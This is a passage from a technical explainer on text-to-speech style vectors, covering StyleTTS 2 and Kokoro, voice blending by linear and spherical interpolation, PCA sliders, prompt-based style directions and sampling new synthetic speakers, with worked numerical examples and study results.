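Here x is one channel, and μ(x) and σ(x) are its mean and standard deviation over the utterance. The scale g(s) and the shift b(s) are each a weighted sum of the numbers in s, plus a constant. The model learns separate weights for each channel.

Suppose a channel holds the values 2, 4 and 6. Its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 1.63, so normalization gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If Ruth's style vector produces a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 3, the channel becomes 2.39, 3 and 3.61. If Daniel's produces a scale of 2 and a shift of −1, it becomes −3.45, −1 and 1.45. Both sets of values rise evenly, but by different amounts and from different starting points.

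The decoder applies AdaIN after each of its activation functions, so changing one number in the style vector can alter many channels in many layers. AdaIN's scale and shift are the same for every frame. A style vector can therefore make a whole sentence slower or brighter, but it cannot place a pause after the third word. Such details have to come from the text. Later layers combine the channels, so a constant shift can still affect vowels and consonants differently.

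*StyleTTS-ZS* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a later model from the same group, keeps one global vector for timbre but replaces the single prosody vector with a sequence of 50, which can describe changes within a sentence. The group found that 50 vectors were enough to reconstruct the prosody of up to 30 seconds of speech almost perfectly. However, a user who wants to edit the prosody by hand has to work with 25,600 numbers instead of 128.

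### Sampling a style that suits the text

The encoders copy a recording's style, which may not suit the new sentence. For example, a style vector from a calm recording of Ruth would make her announce a train crash calmly. StyleTTS 2 can therefore generate a style vector from the text instead, using a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into plausible data.

During training, the model computes the 256 style numbers of a real recording, adds noise to them, and gives the result to a small network K called the denoiser. The denoiser also receives the transcript, and it has to recover the original numbers. Leaving out a factor that balances the noise levels, its loss is

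‖K(E(x) + σε; t, σ) − E(x)‖²

where E(x) is the style of recording x, t is the text, ε is random noise from a standard bell curve and σ is the noise level. When σ is large, the noisy numbers contain almost no information about the style, so the denoiser does best by guessing a style that is typical for the text. This is how it learns that angry sentences tend to go with angry delivery, without anyone labelling the emotions.

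To generate a style, the model starts with random numbers at a noise level of 3, about fifteen times the typical spread of real style vectors. It then lowers σ towards zero while changing s according to

ds/dσ = (s − K(s; t, σ)) / σ

Each step moves s towards the denoiser's current prediction. Suppose one of the numbers in s is 3.0 at σ = 3, and the denoiser predicts 0.3. Lowering σ to 1 leaves a third of the distance to that prediction, so the number becomes 0.3 + 2.7/3 = 1.2. If the denoiser now predicts 0.2, lowering σ to 0.1 leaves a tenth of the new distance, and the number becomes 0.3. The solver that Li, Han and colleagues use also adds fresh noise along the way, so the same text can get a different reading each time. Going from 4 steps to 16 increased the relative variation in pitch between readings from 0.55 to 0.72 with almost no effect on quality, and further steps added little.

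When the training data contain many speakers, the denoiser also receives the style vector of another recording by the same person. Multi-speaker training therefore needs speaker labels, according to the StyleTTS 2 code repository.

Sampling a suitable style made more difference than the second encoder did. Replacing the sampled styles with those of randomly chosen recordings lowered listeners' ratings by 0.46, the largest drop of any component tested, and raised word error rate from 6.5% to 8.8%.

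Li, Han and colleagues had GPT-4 write 500 sentences in five emotions, sampled a style vector for each sentence, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. For a single narrator, the vectors formed a separate cluster for each emotion. For five speakers not in the training data, they clustered by speaker instead. The paper enlarges only one of these speakers' clusters, and the emotions overlapped within it. Such plots distort distances, but these vectors clearly carry identity as well as emotion.

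### Mixing the sampled style with the reference

A user who clones Ruth's voice has two style vectors: one from her recording and one that the diffusion model sampled to fit the text. The released code mixes them with separate weights for the two halves:

timbre half = α · sampled + (1 − α) · reference

prosody half = β · sampled + (1 − β) · reference

The defaults are α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, so the timbre comes mostly from Ruth's recording and the prosody mostly from the text. If a prosody number is 0.4 in the recording and −0.1 in the sample, the mixture is 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.05. The sampled style has no effect when both weights are zero, and the speech varies most and sounds least like Ruth when both are one.

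The settings used in the StyleTTS 2 demonstrations give a rough idea of what each half of the style vector contains. To preserve the background sound of a reference clip, the demonstrations set α to 0 and β to 0.5, which implies that the timbre half encodes the room and microphone as well as the voice. To preserve a speaker's emotion, they set β to 0.1. To make a neutral sentence sound angry, using a style sampled from an angry text, they raise β to 0.9 and α to 0.5. This suggests that the timbre half also carries some of the anger, because otherwise raising α would only make the voice less like the reference speaker's.

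A further setting controls how strongly the text influences the sampled style. The sampler runs the denoiser once with the text and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

K_guided = K_without + w · (K_with − K_without)

If the denoiser predicts 0.1 without the text and 0.3 with it, w = 2 gives 0.5. According to the documentation for *StyleTTS 2*, an unofficial Python package for the model, a higher w makes the speech more emotional.

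In long passages, giving each sentence its own random style makes the narrator's manner change abruptly, but keeping the first sentence's style throughout sounds monotonous. Li, Han and colleagues therefore mix each new style with the previous sentence's style. Their paper gives the new style a weight of 0.7, while the released code gives that weight to the previous one, so copying the paper's number into the code produces a steadier narrator than the paper describes.

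### How natural it sounded in 2023, and since

StyleTTS 2 (2023) describes its model as the first to reach human level on both single-speaker and multi-speaker public data sets. On LJSpeech, which contains 24 hours of audiobook clips read by one narrator, listeners preferred the model's speech to the real recordings by 0.28 points on a 13-point scale. On VCTK, in which 109 people read standard passages, listeners had no significant preference (−0.02).

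The first result is weaker evidence than it seems. Li and colleagues point out that the LJSpeech clips are fragments of longer passages, so a real narrator's intonation may sound odd out of context. One rater complained that some clips sounded like "an actor auditioning for a role". When the model cloned unfamiliar speakers from three seconds of audio, it scored 4.15 out of 5 for naturalness, clearly below the 4.60 for real recordings.

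Training the later StyleTTS-ZS on 60,000 hours of speech instead of 245 didn't close that gap. Listeners still preferred real recordings by 0.44 points for naturalness. But they rated its clones 0.77 points more similar to the reference clip than a second real recording of the same speaker was. Clark and colleagues saw the same pattern in automatic similarity scores.

The leading open models are now much larger and mostly work with speech tokens. Qwen3-TTS was trained on about 20,000 times as much speech as StyleTTS 2. Some of these models follow written instructions. LAION's *MOSS-TTS-Local Voice Acting* (2026), for example, describes an open model with 4.55 billion parameters whose users get a zombie's voice by describing a sunken chest and a phlegmy throat. Current systems can read isolated sentences very convincingly, but the commercial ones in Girard and colleagues' customer-service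 test still sounded less human than actors. StyleTTS 2 is now interesting mainly because its voices are unusually easy to inspect and edit.

### Kokoro's voice tables

Kokoro makes this kind of editing even simpler. It has 82 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as LAION's model, and an independent developer trained it using StyleTTS 2's architecture. Its model card, *Kokoro-82M* (2024), reports that the first public version was trained on less than 100 hours of audio, some of it synthetic speech from commercial systems, and led a public ranking of speech models when it came out. *kokoro 82m* (2025), a copy of the card for version 1.0, reports that version 1.0 was trained on a few hundred hours of audio at a computing cost of about $1,000.

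Kokoro's release includes a set of ready-made voices and most of the network but leaves out the style encoders and the diffusion model, so users can't extract a style vector from a recording. According to Kokoro's model card, the model lacks voice cloning because it was trained on a small amount of data, though developers sometimes withhold an encoder to prevent cloning. Anyone can access the style vectors of the included voices, so people have built slider tools for mixing them and have searched for values that imitate a chosen speaker.

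Each voice is a table of 510 rows and 256 columns, or 130,560 numbers. *Kokoro 82M* (2026), a conversion of the model for Apple devices that includes all 54 standard voices, documents the layout. The length of the text, counted in phoneme symbols, determines the row:

row = length − 1, limited to the range 0 to 509

Columns 0 to 127 of that row are the timbre half, and columns 128 to 255 are the prosody half. A text of 24 symbols uses row 23, and a text of 200 symbols uses row 199.

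The rows differ because each one is an average of the style vectors of utterances of about the length it is used for, and people read a single word differently from a long paragraph. If a user splits a text of 200 symbols into two sentences of 100, Kokoro uses row 99 for both instead of row 199, so the delivery of the same words may change.

Averaging also removes what was distinctive about each utterance, which may be part of why Kokoro's voices tend to sound even-tempered. In *Curb Your Expectations*, a discussion thread about the model's limits, one answer also attributes this to training speech that was mostly synthetic and neutral. Kokoro's delivery can still vary with the words, punctuation and stress marks, since its predictors receive them along with the style vector. But an angry text and a cheerful text of the same length get the same style vector, whereas StyleTTS 2 can sample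 a different one for each.

### Exchanging the halves of two voices

Since the halves are columns in a table, one line of code can combine the timbre half of one voice with the prosody half of another. For example, a new voice could have the timbre half of Bella, one of Kokoro's American female voices, and the prosody half of Adam, an American male voice. Much of the result is predictable from the model's code.

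1. The duration predictor receives the text and Adam's prosody half, so every phoneme lasts exactly as long as it would in Adam's voice.
2. The pitch and energy predictors receive the same half, so the new voice gets Adam's pitch and energy curves, frame by frame.
3. The decoder receives the text, those durations and curves, and Bella's timbre half. It generates a tone at Adam's pitch, together with its overtones, and uses AdaIN to shape the sound with Bella's numbers.

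Suppose Bella takes 2.0 seconds to read the train sentence, at an average pitch of 200 hertz, and Adam takes 1.6 seconds at 110 hertz. These figures are invented, but the pattern should hold for any pair of voices:

| Timbre half | Prosody half | Duration | Average pitch | Timbre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | Bella | 2.0 s | 200 Hz | Bella's |
| Adam | Adam | 1.6 s | 110 Hz | Adam's |
| Bella | Adam | 1.6 s | about 110 Hz | mostly Bella's |
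| Adam | Bella | 2.0 s | about 200 Hz | mostly Adam's |

The third row would probably sound like a woman with an implausibly deep voice, or like somebody else altogether, rather than like Bella in a brisk mood, because a speaker's usual pitch is part of their identity and Kokoro represents it in the prosody half. Li, Jiang and colleagues likewise say that in cloning generally, uncharacteristic prosody makes a voice sound unlike the speaker even when the timbre is right. *U-Style* (2023) uses the term "speaker leakage" for when a style taken from one person makes the result sound partly like that person.

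Kokoro offers a partial remedy, since it computes the pitch as an explicit curve before producing any sound. A user who can edit the code could multiply Adam's curve by 200/110, or about 1.8, before it reaches the decoder. This would raise his pitch into Bella's range but keep his timing and the shape of his melody, including the size of his pitch movements relative to his average.

The timbre half can't affect the durations or the predicted pitch and energy curves, because the networks that compute them never receive it. The prosody half does affect the timbre indirectly, because the decoder receives those curves and has learned from real speech that loud or high-pitched sounds have a different tone from quiet or low ones. In the decoder's training recordings, both halves always described the same utterance, so it was never trained to produce Bella's timbre at Adam's pitch. The result of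 swapping halves between two very different voices may therefore sound less natural than either original.

Conversely, mood leaks into the timbre half. When Ruth is angry, her throat tightens, and the acoustic encoder has to represent that for the decoder to reproduce the recording. Combining calm Ruth's timbre half with angry Ruth's prosody half in StyleTTS 2 should therefore give fast, emphatic speech in a relaxed voice, which listeners may hear as excitement instead of anger.

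None of StyleTTS 2's training losses discourages this overlap, whereas IndexTTS2 penalises its emotion encoder for revealing the speaker. Other models with explicit prosody controls have the same difficulty. *DiffStyleTTS* (2024) predicts pitch, energy and duration and lets users adjust them, but acknowledges that it hasn't separated prosody from the speaker's timbre.

A more basic limit with Kokoro is that an exchange can only recombine what the tables already contain, which is mostly neutral speech. If none of the 54 voices sounds furious, no choice of halves will make Bella sound furious.

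## Blending voices and moving along a direction

A user who exchanges the halves of two Kokoro voices takes each half entirely from one voice. Since a voice is a list of numbers, the user can also choose a point between two voices, or start from one voice and add a vector that should make it higher, slower or angrier. Both are easy to compute, but the new point may lie where the model has learned little, or may differ from the original voice in more ways than the user intended.

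### Straight and curved paths

Linear interpolation between two voices a and b follows a straight line:

v(t) = (1 − t)·a + t·b

At t = 0 the result is a, at t = 1 it is b, and at t = 0.5 it is their average. *Flowtron* (2020) applied this blending to the random numbers from which its model generates speech, and produced a voice that combined characteristics of two readers, Sally and Helen. *1000 African Voices* (2024) blended speaker embeddings to add over 200 African-accented voices to a TTS system, mixing only speakers of the same gender, country and accent.

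Many systems scale every speaker embedding to length one, which places all voices on the surface of a sphere. A straight line between two points on a sphere cuts through the inside. Take the perpendicular vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). Their midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), and its length is √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71. A synthesiser that saw only vectors of length one in training has no experience of such an input. In general, if Ω is the angle between a and b, the midpoint has length

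√((1 + cos Ω)/2)

Recordings of different people had an average cosine of about 0.09 in the sample of read English mentioned earlier. This gives a midpoint length of 0.74, so the perpendicular example is close to a typical pair of speakers.

Spherical interpolation, or slerp, follows the surface instead:

v(t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω)/sin Ω]·a + [sin(tΩ)/sin Ω]·b

For the perpendicular vectors, both weights at the midpoint are sin 45°/sin 90° ≈ 0.71, so the midpoint is (0.71, 0.71), which has length one. *Interpolating Speaker Identities in Embedding Space for Data Expansion* (2025) uses slerp because it keeps the blended embedding at length one and because speaker verification compares embeddings by angle.

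Spherical interpolation showed a modest benefit over linear interpolation. In *VoxMorph*, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026) blended 500 random pairs of same-gender speakers and measured how often a speaker-verification system accepted the blend as both speakers. At a strict threshold, it accepted 67.8% of the spherical blends and 62.6% of the linear ones, a difference of 26 pairs. Intelligibility was practically the same. A third method, "linear averaging", reached only 34.8%. Averaging is the same as linear interpolation at the midpoint, so some other detail of the set-up must explain the gap between the two linear results.

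The choice between linear and spherical interpolation (slerp) hardly matters for some models. CosyVoice 3 rescales the blended vector to length one, which turns the linear midpoint (0.5, 0.5) into the spherical midpoint (0.71, 0.71). Elsewhere, the two methods follow the same path but space the points differently. A quarter of the way along, the linear blend has turned by 18 degrees and the spherical one by 22.5. StyleTTS 2's style vectors have no fixed length, so this argument for slerp doesn't apply to them.

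### What the voices in between sound like

Staying on the sphere doesn't guarantee a good voice, because training speakers cover some parts of it densely and others hardly at all. Abrassart, Obin and Roebel (2026), in *Understanding Hyperspherical Geometry of ECAPA-TDNN Embedding*, studied this in a voice conversion model, which changes the speaker of an existing recording. They drew spherical paths between speakers absent from the training data, then compared paths that passed close to training speakers with paths that stayed far from them, matching the two groups for the angle between endpoints. Speech from the paths close to training speakers generally had fewer word errors, more accurate pitch and higher UTMOS scores.

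A listening test with real target speakers agreed with those automatic path measurements. Fifty people rated naturalness at 2.89 out of 5 for the third of target speakers nearest to the training speakers and 2.30 for the farthest third. The ratings rose to 3.05 and 2.71 when the team trained the speaker encoder to spread the training speakers more evenly over the sphere.

Francis, Gustafsson and Székely (2025), in *Interpolating Speaker Identities for Synthetic Voice Generation*, found a similar pattern in XTTS. XTTS takes two inputs from a reference recording, a speaker embedding and a larger block of "conditioning latents", and the team blended both with the same weights:

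(e, l) = (Σ bᵢeᵢ, Σ bᵢlᵢ), where the weights bᵢ sum to one

One study blended every pair among 20 speakers in seven steps. The output became more similar to a speaker as that speaker's weight rose, with no sudden jump from one identity to the other. But repeated outputs of a blend resembled one another less when few training speakers lay near it. The study did not test how the blends sounded to listeners.

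Murata, Miyazaki and Koriyama (2024), in *An Attribute Interpolation Method in Speech Synthesis by Model Merging*, did ask listeners, and compared embedding blends with an unusual alternative. They trained a separate copy of a FastSpeech 2 variant for each speaker and then averaged the weights of the whole network:

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ_A + α·θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are all the parameters of the two models. If a weight is 0.8 in Ruth's model and 0.2 in Daniel's, it is 0.5 in the halfway model. Averaging can work here because both models started from the same multi-speaker model, so corresponding weights still have roughly the same function. Averaging unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. Forty people rated the naturalness of the original voices and the midpoints.

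| Speakers | Embedding model: originals | Embedding model: midpoint | Separate models: originals | Merged model: midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two women | 4.02 | 4.25 | 3.92 | 4.24 |
| Two men | 3.75 | 3.92 | 3.75 | 3.91 |
| A woman and a man | 3.99 | 3.75 | 4.03 | 3.45 |

Midpoints between two speakers of the same gender sounded at least as natural as the original voices with either method, but midpoints between speakers of different genders sounded less natural, especially with merging. Murata and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which normalises pitch separately for each speaker, so averaging two pitch predictors may not produce an intermediate pitch.

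That explanation is plausible, because voices between male and female can sound natural in other systems. *Generating Multilingual Gender-Ambiguous Text-to-Speech Voices* (2022) placed new voices between the male and female clusters of a speaker space and collected over 14,000 naturalness ratings from 102 people. The most ambiguous voices were rated at least as natural as the baseline voice.

Merging can also set the strength of an emotion. Murata and colleagues merged a speaker's neutral model with the same speaker's emotional one at five strengths, and 50 people ranked the clips by emotional strength. Perfect ordering would give average ranks from 1 to 5. The averages ran from 1.56 to 4.65 for surprise, but only from 2.17 to 3.83 for sadness, perhaps because the speakers' sad recordings differed less from their neutral ones. The method needs no speaker encoder, which is useful when people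 share only finished models. But it requires a complete fine-tuned network for each voice, while an embedding is only a few hundred numbers.

### Finding a direction

A blend needs a second voice to move towards. A direction is more general, since one can add it to any voice:

v′ = v + α·d

The number α sets how far to move. One can also shift the activations inside the network this way, but here v is the vector that goes into the model.

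The simplest way to find a direction from labelled recordings is to subtract one group's average vector from another's, such as the average for calm recordings from the average for angry ones. Averaging many recordings cancels out whatever varies at random between them, such as the words, but not differences that follow the labels, such as a higher proportion of men among the angry speakers than among the calm ones.

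For a property that varies by degree, such as pitch, regression makes better use of the data. It fits a formula

pitch ≈ c + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + … + g_n z_n

to the latent numbers z of many recordings. The list of coefficients g is the gradient, which is the direction in which the predicted pitch rises fastest. If g = (30, 40), with pitch in hertz, one unit of movement along (0.6, 0.8) raises the prediction by 50 hertz, and movement along (0.8, −0.6) leaves it unchanged.

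In *Visualization and Interpretation of Latent Spaces for Controlling Expressive Speech Synthesis*, Tits, Wang and colleagues (2019) used recordings of one actor in eight styles, including an old man and a little monster. They compared latent vectors of eight numbers from three networks: a TTS model with a variational autoencoder, a style classifier and a speaker classifier. For each network, they used linear regression to predict acoustic measurements from the latent vectors, then correlated the predictions with the true values. For average pitch, the correlation was 0.76 in the TTS model, 0.82 in the style classifier and 0.63 in the speaker classifier. The correlation of 0.76 means that a straight direction in the TTS model's latent space accounted for about 58% of the variation in average pitch.

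The team also reduced each space to two dimensions and drew the gradients as arrows, as a map for a future control panel. This lost some information. With the best of three mapping methods, the TTS model's average correlation across the 14 reported measurements fell from 0.71 to 0.61. The team hadn't yet generated speech by moving along the arrows, so the correlations describe how existing recordings differ and don't show that a user could control pitch this way.

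Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions without using labels. The first component is the direction in which the vectors vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the earlier ones. Somebody then has to work out what each component does. In *VoxGenesis* (2024), the leading components reflected differences between speakers, such as gender, and later ones reflected subtler qualities such as emotion.

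The share of variance that a few components capture depends on the encoder. In *Personalized Voice Synthesis through Human-in-the-Loop Coordinate Descent* (2024), the top 16 components captured over 75% of the variance among 2,293 speakers' embeddings. For XTTS, Francis and colleagues needed 26 components to capture about 50% of the variance and 312 to capture 99%.

Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, tested whether moving along a principal component of speech features changes the sound. They applied PCA to averaged features from WavLM, a general-purpose speech network, then added multiples of one component to every frame of a recording and turned the result back into audio. The first component correlated with pitch, gender and jitter (small irregularities in pitch). Moving along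 it shifted average pitch between about 100 and 300 hertz but changed loudness by only 5 decibels. Moving along the second component could shift loudness from 40 to 70 decibels.

Components can give fairly separate control, at least over properties that didn't already share a component. But pitch stopped responding about four standard deviations from the average, and jitter didn't change systematically, even though the first component correlated with it more strongly than any other component did. So a component that correlates with a property in recordings may not control it.

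People can't always hear what a component represents, even when its variance is large. Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LISE*, played 25 listeners the speakers with the highest and lowest values on each of 35 components, then asked them to sort further speakers into the two groups. With PCA, listeners were right 59.1% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and accuracy exceeded 70% for only four components. With the paper's own method, which keeps the components nearly perpendicular but lets them only add to a voice, accuracy rose to 83.9% and exceeded 70% for 32 components. The listeners heard real speakers, who may have differed in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that the components would make good sliders for adjusting a voice.

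### The six sliders of StyleTTS2 Studio

In December 2024, the developer Wismut (2024) released *StyleTTS2 Studio*, a program that adjusts StyleTTS 2's 256-number style vector with six sliders: gender, tone, quality, enunciation, pace and style. The developer generated 50 random voices, labelled each for these features and used PCA to reduce the vector to six numbers. According to the program's description, better features and more labels would probably improve the results.

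Ordinary PCA can't guarantee that the six components match their names, because it doesn't use labels. It would find the same components if the developer had labelled the voices for age or accent. The program loads the labels but doesn't use them to build a voice. Somebody must have matched the names to the components separately, and no published measurement shows how well they fit.

A second problem lies in how the program rebuilds the voice. Let v be the base voice, m the average voice and P a table whose six columns are the components, each of length one and perpendicular to the others. When a user selects a base voice, the program sets the sliders to

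c = Pᵀ(v − m)

This measures how far the voice lies from the average along each component. The user moves the sliders to new values c′, and the program computes

v_new = m + Pc′

The base voice v doesn't appear in the second formula. It affects the result only through six numbers, and everything else that made it distinct is gone. That missing part is the remainder:

r = v − m − Pc

Suppose a voice has three numbers instead of 256, and there is one slider instead of six. Let m be (0, 0, 0), the component (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the base voice (2, 1, 3). The slider starts at 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Even if the user doesn't move it, the program returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0), which differs from the base voice because the program drops the remainder, (0.8, −0.6, 3). A second base voice, (2, 1, −3), also has a slider value of 2, so the program would return the same voice for both.

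The repair is to add the remainder back:

v_new = m + Pc′ + r = v + P(c′ − c)

The base voice now changes only by the amount the user moves the sliders. With the slider at 2, the result is (2, 1, 3) again. With the slider at 3, it is (2.6, 1.8, 3), whereas the unrepaired program would give (1.8, 2.4, 0).

Francis and colleagues use this repair in XTTS. Users edit 26 components of a blended voice, and the system preserves the rest. This solves only part of their problem, because XTTS also needs the conditioning latents, which a separate network has to predict from the edited embedding. Its predictions had a cosine similarity of only 0.64 with the real latents. Voices that went through the whole process were less similar to the originals than voices made from the full embeddings.

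Keeping the remainder also has a drawback. In the gender-ambiguity study, the first two components held most of the information about gender, but other components held some too. If a user moves a man's voice towards the female end of a gender slider, the remainder may therefore still contain male characteristics. The unrepaired program discards the whole remainder, so it might produce a more typical woman's voice, but one that doesn't resemble the original man's.

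*StyleTTS2 Studio* may also weaken its sliders by keeping StyleTTS 2's default mixing weights. If the synthesiser applies these weights as the released code does, a sampled style replaces 70% of the prosody half, and a change to pace reaches the speech at less than a third of its strength.

### Directions between two written prompts

Parler-TTS is an open model that takes a written description of the voice. A user can ask for someone who speaks "quickly" or "slowly", but adverbs are a clumsy way to request a speed in between. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Fine-Grained and Within-Utterance Speaking Style Control in Text-to-Speech Models*, took two descriptions that differed only in such a word. The model's text encoder turns the word into one vector e_s in the source description and another, e_t, in the target description. The method then computes

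d = ½(e_t − e_s)

e′ = e_s + α·d

The model receives the source word at α = 0, the target word at α = 2, and a vector halfway between them at α = 1. The rest of the description stays the same.

The team generated 400 audiobook sentences for each change. Fifteen people also listened to clips from before and after each change and rated the difference from −2 (changed in the opposite direction) to +2 (fully changed).

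| Change | Measured effect at α = 2 | Rating at α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female to male | 99% classified as male | 0.09 | 0.12 | 1.74 |
| Male to female | 100% classified as female | 0.18 | 0.62 | 2.00 |
| High to low pitch | −36.1 Hz | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.71 |
| Low to high pitch | +35.8 Hz | 0.68 | 1.18 | 1.62 |
| Quick to slow | −1.4 syllables per second | 0.26 | 0.75 | 1.62 |
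| Slow to quick | +1.6 syllables per second | 0.43 | 1.45 | 1.77 |

The results at α = 2 are the least informative because the vector is then the target word's own, so they mainly confirm that Parler-TTS follows its prompts. The method adds the intermediate settings. Pitch and speed changed gradually but unevenly. When speech went from slow to quick, listeners heard most of the change by the halfway point. Gender changed more abruptly, and listeners heard almost no change halfway from female to male.

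Kang and colleagues also moved beyond the two words that define a direction. At α = 3, at most 2% of outputs failed, meaning they were silent, unvoiced, cut short or far too long. The pitch change grew to 42.8 hertz in the low-to-high direction but stayed at 36.1 hertz in the high-to-low direction. Larger values mostly made the effects erratic and caused more failures. Moving backwards was riskier: 59% of outputs failed at α = −2 on the female-to-male direction, which should make a voice more feminine than the word "female" does.

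Changing style in the middle of a sentence needed a different method. When the team replaced only the style vectors halfway through, average pitch fell by 4.3 hertz when they asked for a lower voice and by 2.4 hertz when they asked for a higher one. Parler-TTS predicts each speech token using stored results from the earlier ones, so the first few seconds of speech establish the style, and the model then mostly continues what it has already produced.

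To get around this, they started a second generation in the target style and ran it for 48 tokens. At the transition, they copied its stored results over the beginning of those from the original generation. They also blocked access to the remaining old tokens, except the most recent 256. From the first three seconds to the last three, pitch now rose by 27.4 hertz or fell by 12.4, depending on the requested change, and speed rose by 1.02 syllables per second or fell by 2.29. Some of the decreases may be ordinary drift, since the failed attempts also ended slightly lower and slower regardless of the requested change.

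Listeners noticed the intended change in 88% to 96% of these clips. Without the block on old tokens, they noticed it in 56% to 85%, but speaker similarity between the two ends of the clip was higher, at 0.90 to 0.91 instead of 0.81 to 0.86. A stronger change of style came with a greater change of identity. The rise in pitch took 3.3 seconds to reach 80% of its final size, which suits a narrator who gradually becomes tense but is too slow to stress a single word. The method also worked on IndexTTS2, where a classifier detected the intended change of emotion in 71% to 87% of long sentences.

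### Why one slider moves several properties

When two properties are correlated in the training data, a direction meant to change one tends to change the other too. Suppose men made eight of ten angry recordings but only two of ten calm ones, and each voice has two coordinates, depth (1 for men, −1 for women) and anger (1 or 0). The angry group averages (0.6, 1) and the calm group (−0.6, 0), so the difference between them is (1.2, 1). Adding this difference to a calm woman's voice at (−1, 0) moves it to (0.2, 1). The voice is now angry, but its depth is also slightly closer to the men's than to the women's.

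If the same people recorded both moods, one could subtract each person's calm vector from their angry one and average the differences, which removes the bias. Otherwise, given a direction g of length one for depth, one can subtract the part of d that lies along it:

d′ = d − (d·g)g

Here g = (1, 0) and d·g = 1.2, so subtracting the component along g leaves (0, 1). The subtraction also removes any deepening of the voice that is a real part of sounding angry, and it assumes that a single straight direction represents depth everywhere in the space.

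Moving along a single straight direction often doesn't change style in the same way for every voice. In *HiStyle*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted style embeddings from several encoders and found that they grouped first by the speaker's timbre. Differences in style, such as how much the pitch varied, appeared only within each speaker's cluster. If the direction from calm to angry differs between clusters, one global direction fits no speaker exactly. The path can also curve within a single voice, so that a small step along a straight line changes the mood but a larger one produces unrealistic speech.

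Labels that people attach afterwards hide these mixtures. Listeners in the *LISE* study described two of the easiest components to recognise as "slower-paced female" and "young female, rapid tempo". Labelling either one "pace" would be partly right, but users wouldn't expect the slider to change the speaker's gender too. Components were similarly mixed in the 2024 work on personalised voices, which applied PCA to VITS, another open TTS model. Most of them changed pitch together with other qualities.

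Users sometimes want to change several features of speech together. Clear speech for language learners, for example, is slower, higher-pitched and more carefully articulated than ordinary speech. To simplify control over these related changes, Nishihara, Wells and colleagues (2024) applied PCA to the style-token weights of a model trained on plain and clear speech (*Low-dimensional Style Token Control for Hyperarticulated Speech Synthesis*).

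*RIVET* (2026) notes that repeating or reversing an edit can also make a voice drift from its original identity. Drift can occur when someone generates audio, encodes it and edits the new vector, because each pass loses or alters some information. The arithmetic itself doesn't cause drift, since adding d to a vector and then subtracting it restores the same numbers. Keeping the original vector and applying every change to it avoids this source of drift.

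## Sampling new voices and searching for a chosen one

Blends and sliders start from voices that a user already has. A game studio that needs two hundred villagers' voices, none belonging to a real person, can instead sample new points from the latent space. A person who lost their voice to throat cancer may want a particular voice of which no recording exists. They have to search the latent space for it, with a listener or a program judging each attempt.

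### Fitting a distribution to speakers

Speaker generation creates new voices by fitting a probability distribution to the training speakers' embeddings and sampling embeddings from it. Arbitrary embeddings are a poor source of voices because they may lie far from every speaker in the training data.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, and 70% of speakers cluster around −1 and the rest around 2. One bell curve fitted to all speakers would centre on −0.1, where there may be few speakers. A mixture of two bell curves, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, describes these speakers much better. To invent a speaker, one picks a curve at random according to the weights and draws a number from it.

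Stanton, Shannon and colleagues (2021), in *Speaker Generation*, built a system called TacoSpawn this way. It extends Tacotron, which has a row of numbers for each training speaker, and models those rows as

p(s | c) = Σ α_k(c) · N(s; μ_k(c), σ_k²(c))

Here s is a speaker embedding, c is the speaker's gender and region, and N is a normal distribution. A small network outputs the weights α, centres μ and spreads σ for each value of c, so a user can request, for example, a British woman's voice. Training adjusts this network to raise the average log p over the real speakers' embeddings.

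The team stopped the mixture from influencing the rows. Otherwise, training could have increased the probability density without limit by shrinking all the rows towards one point, while the synthesiser amplified the tiny remaining differences between them.

How well the mixture works also depends on the kind of embedding. When Stanton and colleagues replaced the learned rows with d-vectors from a speaker-recognition network, the mixture fitted badly. The sampled voices were much farther from the training voices (0.35) than the training voices were from one another (0.20, on the distance scale explained below). More flexible distributions may help with such embeddings. *Active Learning for Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Informative Sample Collection* (2025) uses a diffusion model to sample embeddings like those of unlabelled YouTube speakers.

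### Testing whether the voices are varied and new

Sampled voices can be too similar to one another even when each one sounds fine. *Synth2Aug* (2020) had this problem when it sampled from a mixture of three Gaussians fitted to 2,218 speakers. The average cosine similarity between two sampled voices was almost 0.5, compared with about 0.185 between a sampled voice and a real training voice.

Stanton and colleagues designed a test for such failures. They synthesised speech in the training voices and in an equal number of sampled ones, converted it to d-vectors, and defined the distance between two voices as one minus the cosine similarity of their d-vectors. For each voice, they found the distance to its nearest neighbour in a group, then took the median of these distances.

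The distance between neighbouring training voices provides a baseline for judging sampled voices. If sampled voices lie farther than this from the training voices, they probably don't sound like real people, and if they lie closer, the system is probably copying the training voices. If the sampled voices lie closer than this to one another, they lack variety.

| Training speakers | Training voice to nearest training voice | Sampled voice to nearest training voice | Sampled voice to nearest sampled voice |
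|---|---|---|---|
| 1,230 American audiobook readers | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 1,468 speakers from four countries | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 1,100 Americans | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The match is almost perfect, but the test is better at detecting a lack of variety than at detecting copies. In the team's early experiments, a single synthetic voice reading two different sets of text was 0.15 away from itself, while neighbouring training voices were 0.20 apart, so even an exact copy would look only slightly too close. The median would also hardly change if one sampled voice in ten were a copy.

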